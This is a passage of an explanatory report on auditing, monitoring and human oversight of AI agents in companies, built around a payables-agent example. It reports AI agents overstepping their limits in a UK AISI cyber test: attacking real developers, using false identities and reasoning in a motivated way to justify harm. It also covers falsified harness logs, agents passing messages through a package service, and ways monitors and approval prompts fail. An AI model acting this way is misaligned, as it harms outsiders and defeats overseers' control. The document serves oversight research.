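Shaw tested a related problem, the loss of records in a crash, on a policy decision point that stores each decision in a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that the system had already sent out, but every chain still passed verification.

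The normal version saves each decision before returning it, and returns nothing if the save fails. In 70 runs covering 13 types of fault and about 156,000 requests, every decision it returned was in the chain. Saving first makes it slower. On the laptop Shaw used, it could sustain about 58 decisions a second for one customer, which is still far more than the payables agent needs for its 400 tool calls a day.

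Shaw's results also show why an auditor should not treat a logged approval as proof that the action was carried out. If the log shows that the policy engine approved a payment of 4,200 euros, the money may still not have been sent. In 287 cases the system recorded a decision but the requesting program never received an answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the program's deadline.

A company also has to decide who keeps the trusted copy of the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes a code for each batch of records on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that signs every call needing a credential and passes the latest hash to the service it contacts, so many outsiders hold a copy.

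Neither design guarantees a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals and warn that entries written after an attacker takes over the agent's computer are unreliable. In *Agent Authenticator*, actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, reach the log only if the agent's own software reports them.

### Comparing independent logs

A log's hash chain can verify even when the entries are false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated the hashes from the false records.

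Careful reading helped only a little in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked AI and human readers to identify them. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A second log, kept outside the harness's control, worked much better. It recorded every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. The researchers compared the two logs, treating items found only in the outside log as omissions and items found only in the harness's log as inventions or alterations. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

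It also exposed a real fault in a harness called SWE-agent. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Replies went missing in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the comparison could miss a false log entry. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the record of messages contained the same false result as the harness's log. The record of programs showed the real result because it included the test's exit code, which indicated failure. A second log is therefore most useful when it is recorded close to where an action takes effect, which for the payables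 agent is at the bank.

Suppose a clerk compares the agent's log with the bank statement each morning:

| Agent's log | Bank statement | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros, account on file | 1,200 euros, same account | The records agree |
| 900 euros, account on file | Nothing | The bank refused or delayed the payment, or the log is wrong |
| 4,200 euros, account on file | 4,200 euros, different account | Something changed the account, or the log is wrong |
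| Nothing | 2,600 euros | The log missed a payment, or someone else used the agent's access |

A comparison like this shows discrepancies but not their causes. Matching records is also hard if the agent makes several payments of the same amount, so both systems should record a shared reference, such as the invoice number.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed, hash-chained log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Because the account is shared, Zhao considers it undecidable whether the fourth email broke company policy until another record identifies the sender.

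Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to confirm that it followed a rule. Suppose the agents at two companies have identical logs, but a person approved every payment at the first company, while the agent at the second made one extra payment without approval and did not log it. An auditor who reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both companies, so "every payment was approved" would be wrong for one of them. Disproving the claim takes only one confirmed payment and a complete approval log with no approval for it.

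Comparing logs is more useful when the logs are more separate. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the agent software OpenClaw, describes a tool call that appears in the program's log but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. This check takes little effort, but someone with full control of the computer could change both files.

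Some actions also leave a record only in the log. A company can check a logged payment against the bank's records, but reading a file changes nothing that it could check later. According to Korman, Microsoft's audit log records Copilot's use of a file as a Copilot interaction, not as ordinary file access by the user. In 2025, when the interaction entry lacked the file's name, a customer had no file-access entry to compare it with.

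### Agents outside the company's records

Comparison may at least help a company notice an agent it never registered. For instance, an employee might write a short script that sends invoices to a language model and runs the commands it returns. The script has no directory entry, no communication compliance policy covers it, and the company's systems will probably record its actions under the employee's name.

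In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents they had. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Token Security, which sells tools for securing agents, commissioned the survey and that it drew 418 responses. The headline slightly overstates the result, since the 82% had already found these agents. The survey can't count agents that nobody has found.

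*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why the usual tools miss AI agents. A network monitor records an encrypted connection, often to an address that many unrelated services share, but can't identify which program opened it. It also can't detect a model that runs entirely on the laptop. A software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss a script, which needs no installer.

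Security software on a laptop can watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that contacts an outside service and then runs commands. Ordinary developer tools also behave this way. Canale and Soulis tested two rules for detecting such behaviour, and both flagged every harmless program they had built to act like an agent.

Their own open-source detector also checks the program's settings, its installation history and which service it contacts. In a small test on a single workstation, it flagged none of the harmless lookalikes and found each of 12 test agents in most runs. It can link some traffic to an AI provider only for the one to five minutes that the computer keeps the provider's address in memory.

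The scan runs once an hour, and about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, the eight scans in a working day would detect the agent at least once about 96% of the time. But if the scans happen on the hour, they could all miss an agent that always runs at ten past.

Personal accounts and outside services are even harder to monitor. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis cite, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. If an employee photographs a contract and uploads it to a personal chatbot account from their own phone, the company's laptop, network and audit log will have no record of it. An agent that runs on another company's servers leaves no record on the laptop either. If the employee has given it access to their mailbox, the mail system may record the connection,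 but the company would need the agent provider's records to learn what the agent did with the emails.

Registration doesn't guarantee a full record either. OpenAI discovered this when agents it was running itself used a package service as a message board. Even when the logs contain every action, a reviewer still has to tell which permitted actions were wrong.

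## Whether permitted activity can be told apart from misconduct

Suppose a fraudster knows that the payment system sends money only to the bank account on a supplier's record. The fraudster phones the company, poses as the supplier and persuades a clerk to change the account. Two days later the payables agent receives a forged invoice for 4,200 euros. The invoice has the supplier's usual layout and the purchase order number for goods that have just arrived. The agent looks up the supplier, reads the altered bank details and pays.

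A fraudulent payment can pass checks on identity, permission, amount and message tone. For example, an agent might use its own credential to send less than 5,000 euros to the account on file for an approved supplier. The invoice matches the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and the agent's confirmation email is polite. The agent's log also matches the bank statement when a clerk compares them the next morning. The company may not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks for its money.

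The agent had authorised access, because the rules allowed this payment. But the company had granted that access so the agent could pay what the company owed, and it did not owe this money. A program can check whether a request is authorised by comparing it with a rule. To check whether the request fits the purpose of the access, somebody has to know why the company granted it and whether the facts behind the request are true, which can't be learned from the request alone.

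Narrow permissions reduce this gap but don't close it. A permission to make one payment of up to 4,200 euros for one invoice rules out most misuse, but it would still have allowed this fraud, which was a payment within those limits. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that verifying an agent's identity isn't enough to govern it, because the decision to allow an action also depends on which tools the agent calls and whether its behaviour stays consistent with company policy.

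In this example, a false record misled the agent. An agent can also follow a hidden instruction in an invoice, or exceed its purpose without any outside influence, for example by splitting a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments to avoid involving a clerk. A check that catches one of these problems may well miss the others.

### What each check observes

Policy checks examine the content of each tool call. Raghav and colleagues, who work at the company SuperAgentX AI, describe a request by who is asking, the action, the resource it affects and the context. Their policy engine returns two things:

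Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

where *q* is the request, Π is the set of policies, *d* is the decision and Γ is a set of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit entry. For the forged invoice, the context could include the date on which someone last changed the bank details. If that was less than 30 days ago, the engine could require a clerk to phone the supplier before the payment goes out, using the number on file before the change.

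This rule would stop the fraud, and it needs no judgement from a language model. But somebody has to think of it in advance, and a fraudster who knew about it could wait 31 days. The supplier database must also pass the date to the policy engine, which an old finance system may not support.

Another approach is to track where data came from. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) describes agent memory in which each entry has a timestamp, a source and a trust score. The paper is mainly about malicious instructions that stay in memory until a later event triggers them. For example, a supplier's email in March might plant a note that redirects payments starting in June, when nobody would connect the change to the email. If the note still carries the label "outside email", the payment system can refuse to take an account number from it.

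The altered supplier record would pass, because the account number came from the company's own database. To catch it, the software would have to trace the number back through the clerk's edit to a phone call that nobody had verified. Labels are also hard to keep accurate once a language model has processed the text. If the agent reads an invoice, a contract and its own notes and then writes a summary, software can't reliably determine which source influenced which sentence. A cautious system would label the whole summary as untrusted, but since every invoice comes from outside the company, it would soon label nearly everything the agent wrote as untrusted.

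Anomaly detection compares an agent's activity with its usual pattern, as insider-risk scoring does. Huang and colleagues think this may work better for agents than for people, because an agent's normal behaviour is easier to define. They also say the hard part is telling legitimate adaptation from malicious compromise. An agent that suddenly opens old contracts may have been hijacked or may be working on a difficult invoice.

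Some anomalies are rare enough to investigate every time. If the company has 1,000 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, an alert on the first payment to a new account will go off about once a week, and a clerk can check each one by phone. An alert on unusually high spending would go off at the end of every month, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

A task-adherence check compares each step with the job the agent received. If the job is to pay invoice 1187, exporting the supplier list isn't part of it, so the check should catch many planted instructions. It would still allow payment of a forged invoice if paying that invoice was the job. It would also allow the agent to split a 12,000-euro invoice, even if company rules forbid this, because splitting it serves the job. To catch such shortcuts, the check also needs the company's rules on how the job may be done.

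The last approach uses a second model as a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a language model to review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. This is the most flexible of these checks. The monitor might flag that a supplier with the same bank for ten years changed it two days before an invoice, even if nobody had written a rule about that. But it needs the history of the record to do so. If it receives only the current bank details, it has the same false information as the agent.

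The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests advanced models, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when violations are rare. Suppose a large company's monitor checks 100,000 messages a day, including agents' requests to tools, and 10 of them are violations. If it flags 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will catch nine violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

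In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*dv* / (*dv* + *f*(*N* − *v*))

where *N* is the number of messages, *v* is the number of violations, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The second term in the denominator is the problem, because nearly all messages are innocent. The table shows how the result changes if the company improves the monitor, or applies the original one only to high-impact actions.

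| What the company does | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100,000 messages | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Raises detection to 100% | 10 of 10 | About 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Cuts false alarms to 0.1% | 9 of 10 | About 100 | 8% |
| Checks only 1,000 high-impact actions | About 7 of 10 | About 10 | 42% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of alerts that are real much more than improving the detection rate, which hardly changes it. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent messages.

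The last row assumes that eight of the ten violations are among the 1,000 high-impact actions, such as payments, changes to bank details and transfers of data out of the company. The monitor's accuracy is unchanged, but a larger share of its alerts are real because violations are now 80 times as common among the actions it checks. A reviewer gets about 17 alerts a day, of which about seven are real.

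If violations were spread evenly over all messages, checking only high-impact actions would leave the share of alerts that are real at 0.9%, and the company would miss nearly all the violations. It might still choose to do this, because each violation it stopped would save more money. But two violations a day in this example would go unchecked, and small violations can prepare for large ones. The clerk's change to the supplier's bank details, for instance, may have looked like routine data entry.

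A company could also send the 1,009 alerts to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 18 alerts would remain, and about 8 of them would be real. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An honest email about a waived late fee, for example, might trigger false alerts from both monitors for the same reason.

### What the measurements can support

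Dai and colleagues measured much worse rates than those in the example for their best AI reader of altered logs. At those rates, the same 100,000 messages would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. The comparison is rough because their test concerned false log entries, not fraudulent payments.

Small tests can also make a monitor look more accurate than the evidence supports. Dai and colleagues' comparison of two logs raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 84 unaltered records. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6% (3/84), which would mean about 3,600 false alarms a day at this company. A tester would need about 33,000 innocent messages without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one innocent message in 11,000.

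The largest search with published numbers here is Anthropic's review of its own records, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that also turned out to have internet access.

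Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. The staged design made the search feasible, since no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. Checking only what seems risky can also miss incidents, as happened with the fourth, which was in transcripts that Anthropic had mistakenly left out.

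The result is weaker evidence of how many incidents the search might have missed. The search found all four known cases, but one that detects only 47% of incidents would still do so about one time in 20. The known cases may also have been easier to find than the unknown ones. To estimate a detection rate properly, a company would have to plant realistic violations in its records and count how many the monitor flags.

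### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cybersecurity test used permitted access in ways nobody had intended. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models attempted the challenge over 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet.

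Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people's vigilance. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

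UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them escaped its sandbox. It did this partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a skilled human attacker could use. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It did not anticipate that an agent would use the connection against real people. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

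Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. UK AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. The faulty description doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs with a correct description.

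In access-control terms, an agent with internet access and no prohibition did nothing unauthorised, since every connection was allowed. But the institute had assigned a simulated network as the target, and most people would understand that this excluded strangers' systems. A company relies on the same kind of understanding when it tells its payables agent to get a disputed invoice settled without saying that the agent must not impersonate the finance director.

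A task-adherence check might also have passed these actions, because the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. Source tracking would have helped little, since no outsider had planted an instruction to start the attack. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, so resistance to planted instructions evidently does not prevent an agent from exceeding the instructions it was given.

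The institute discovered the incident on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, and the alert concerned the route the data took rather than what the agent was doing. The agent might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used only ordinary web connections.

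The institute had no real-time monitor built for this test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it has since scanned around 40,000 past transcripts (nearly four million messages) for similar behaviour it had missed. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluations, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

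### Replaying the incident with clearer evidence

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had often described the people it targeted as simulated. If it had simply misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the most serious run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

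Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses to its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

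After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit prohibition therefore helped a great deal, and a company should write such limits down. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for a rule that protects outsiders, so the company also has to enforce the limit outside the model. The test may understate how well a written rule works, because the prohibition appeared in the agent's summary rather than in its operator's instructions, where a company would normally put it.

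Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since asking only whether the maintainer was real gave clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in three models.

An agent in the middle of a difficult task may judge its own next step badly, but the same model can often judge that step correctly when asked about it separately. A company could therefore have a fresh copy of the model, or a different model, check each high-impact action against the facts and the limits of the task. This monitor would need to get the facts from independent records. In the replays, Mythos 5 mostly gave the right answer only after the researchers had added evidence, so a monitor that relied on the agent's own summary might repeat the agent's mistake.

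The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which a human maintainer who uses such assistants might also have. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

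A monitor that accepts such a justification will pass the action. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. A model's reasoning often contains no admission of harm either. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

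To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
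| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

The two models at 0% refrained from attacking for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A company that counted only completed violations would rate them equally, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often where the obstacles were smaller. Similarly, a payables agent may have made no forbidden payments only because the payment system refused each attempt. The company should review the refused requests as evidence about the agent.

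Other rates in the table are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 often ran out of text space before finishing, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models often suspected a test. This makes these models' behaviour in real work harder to predict. All the scenarios were security challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far the results apply to other work, such as paying invoices.

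A company that uses an agent for office work can list the actions that would do the most damage, even though it can't list every improper means the agent might find. Such actions include changing bank details, writing to someone the company has never dealt with and creating an account on an outside service. The payables agent rarely needs to take any of these steps to pay an invoice. The policy engine can hold each one until a person has checked the facts behind it, and that person will have more time for each check if such actions are rare.

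## Whether human review amounts to oversight

Holding a risky action for a clerk to review helps only if the clerk would notice that something is wrong. Vendors often treat the control itself as the oversight. In *Why zero-trust security strategies are vital in the AI era*, Chambers quotes Microsoft vice president Herain Oberoi as saying that zero trust "aligns closely" with the EU AI Act's requirements, including human oversight.

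A person can oversee an agent in at least four roles. An approver decides whether to allow an action before it happens. A watcher follows the agent as it works and can stop it. A reviewer examines samples or alerts afterwards. A rule-setter decides what the agent may do and which actions need a person.

| Role | Time | Information | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Enough to check each request before the action is due | The request, plus independent records such as the account on file | Knows the payment rules and the usual frauds | Can refuse, even if a supplier complains |
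| Watcher | Constant attention, and seconds or minutes to react | A live view of the agent's actions | Recognises trouble early | Can halt the agent without its cooperation |
| Reviewer | Enough to investigate each item | The full record of the run, plus outside evidence | Can reconstruct what happened | Can reverse the action or reach someone who can |
| Rule-setter | Days, before launch and after each incident | Past losses, refused requests and near-misses | Understands both the business and the permission system | Can change the limits or withdraw the agent |

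Filling one oversight role doesn't fill the others. The compliance officer who reads the payables agent's emails may review them well, but can't stop a payment that has already been sent. A watcher who looks away for ten minutes can miss a burst of 40 payments. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert and the power to stop the run, but misjudged what they were seeing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

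The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly systems that have certain sensitive uses or serve as safety components of regulated products. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops or markets the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

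- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It has no similar rule for other high-risk systems, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

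The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that even proper use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

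Deployers who control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires the log to identify the people who verified a result.

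*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and in how people exercise oversight. For example, a log might show that a clerk approved invoice 1187 at 10:02 but not whether the clerk opened it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart is not enough. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

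These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and a year later for those in regulated products, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed both dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendment also softened a separate duty, so that companies must now support their staff in reaching a sufficient knowledge of AI rather than ensure that they reach it.

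The payables agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications and scoring people's credit among the high-risk uses, but not paying suppliers. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, says a system can't be high-risk under that list if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. It adds that human involvement does not remove high-risk status, and that several agents working together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system.

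A company could still come under the rules by accident. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the company adapted the finance department's agent to rank job applicants, it could take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements.

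### Alert queues and approval prompts under Article 14

Even where Article 14 doesn't apply, its five abilities are a useful test of a vendor's claim to offer oversight.

| Ability | Alert queue | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Partly, because it shows only what a rule or classifier flagged | Partly, because it shows one action at a time |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Needs training | Needs training, and frequent prompts may make the bias worse |
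| Interpret the output | Only with access to other records | Only with access to other records |
| Override or reverse the output | Often too late | Yes, before the action |
| Stop the system safely | Needs a separate halt | Blocks one action, so it also needs a separate halt |

An alert queue alone would not meet Article 14 for a system that can do serious harm in minutes. An approval prompt comes closer, because the reviewer can refuse. But a clerk who sees only "Pay 4,200 euros to an approved supplier?" can't tell a good payment from a bad one. Either tool could be part of a compliant design if the company added a working way to stop the system, independent records, and trained reviewers with enough time to do the job.

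*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) makes the vendors' case in more detail, matching narrow permissions, automatic tripwires, a manual stop and tamper-evident logs to parts of Article 14. The controls do support those parts, but they don't provide a person who knows when to use the manual stop. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for finding that person.

### How well people judge approval prompts

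The best evidence on approval prompts comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so high approval rates don't prove carelessness. Testing whether users notice harmful commands requires deliberately including some.

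Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The reviewers were 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier for blocking commands stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

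The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who had to approve all 400 of the payables agent's daily tool calls would reach the 50th in little more than an hour.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions may have favoured it. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so a clerk who is accountable for the money might check more carefully. The study also can't separate automation bias from boredom or haste. Because the testers didn't know what it measured, it can't show whether a warning about automation bias would have helped. A company could find out by planting harmless test requests among those its clerks review, before and after training.

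The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

In the study, using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because the testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. The testers probably had little information that the classifier lacked. A clerk who phones a supplier gets new information, and so is likely to help more than one who rereads the same request.

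People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers in them, because many users may just want a different approach.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some of these commands automatically. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly every command and removes most of the protection.

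### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on the same research, says the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

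Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving to watching. This is plausible, though people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from the others at the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They were paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well. They were also at their screens, whereas the payables agent may start work on an email that arrives at night.

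Anthropic also studied almost a million tool calls made through its public programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that was hardest to check. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, with limited information about the customers' systems.

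A company's own agent may not resemble this average, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo many changes. The payables agent makes 400 tool calls a day, and 40 of them, or 10%, send money. That is more than 12 times the share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data.

### How many hours review takes

The large company whose monitor checks 100,000 messages a day gets about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If each alert takes three minutes, the daily workload is

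1,009 × 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 50 hours

A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day would get through 120 alerts, so the company would need nine reviewers. Each would see about 112 alerts a day, of which, on average, one would be a real violation.

In three minutes, a reviewer can read an email and look up a supplier, but often can't phone anyone. At 15 minutes per alert, the same queue would take about 252 hours a day and need 42 reviewers. If the company monitored only its 1,000 high-impact actions, it would get about 17 alerts, which one person could review at that pace in a little over four hours.

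Managers may be tempted to cut the time per alert. At 30 seconds each, two people could clear all 1,009 in a day, and the company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every one. The number of completed reviews is therefore weak evidence of oversight. Chambers quotes another Microsoft vice president, Alym Rayani, who says that teams using Microsoft's AI agent for phishing alerts resolve six times as many as teams without it. That figure counts every alert the teams close, whether or not they judged it correctly.

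### Whether human approval can scale

Some security specialists conclude that companies should rely much less on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. If 1,000 agents each made 400 tool calls a day, and a person spent ten seconds approving each call, the approvals would take more than 1,100 hours a day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic warns against requiring approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

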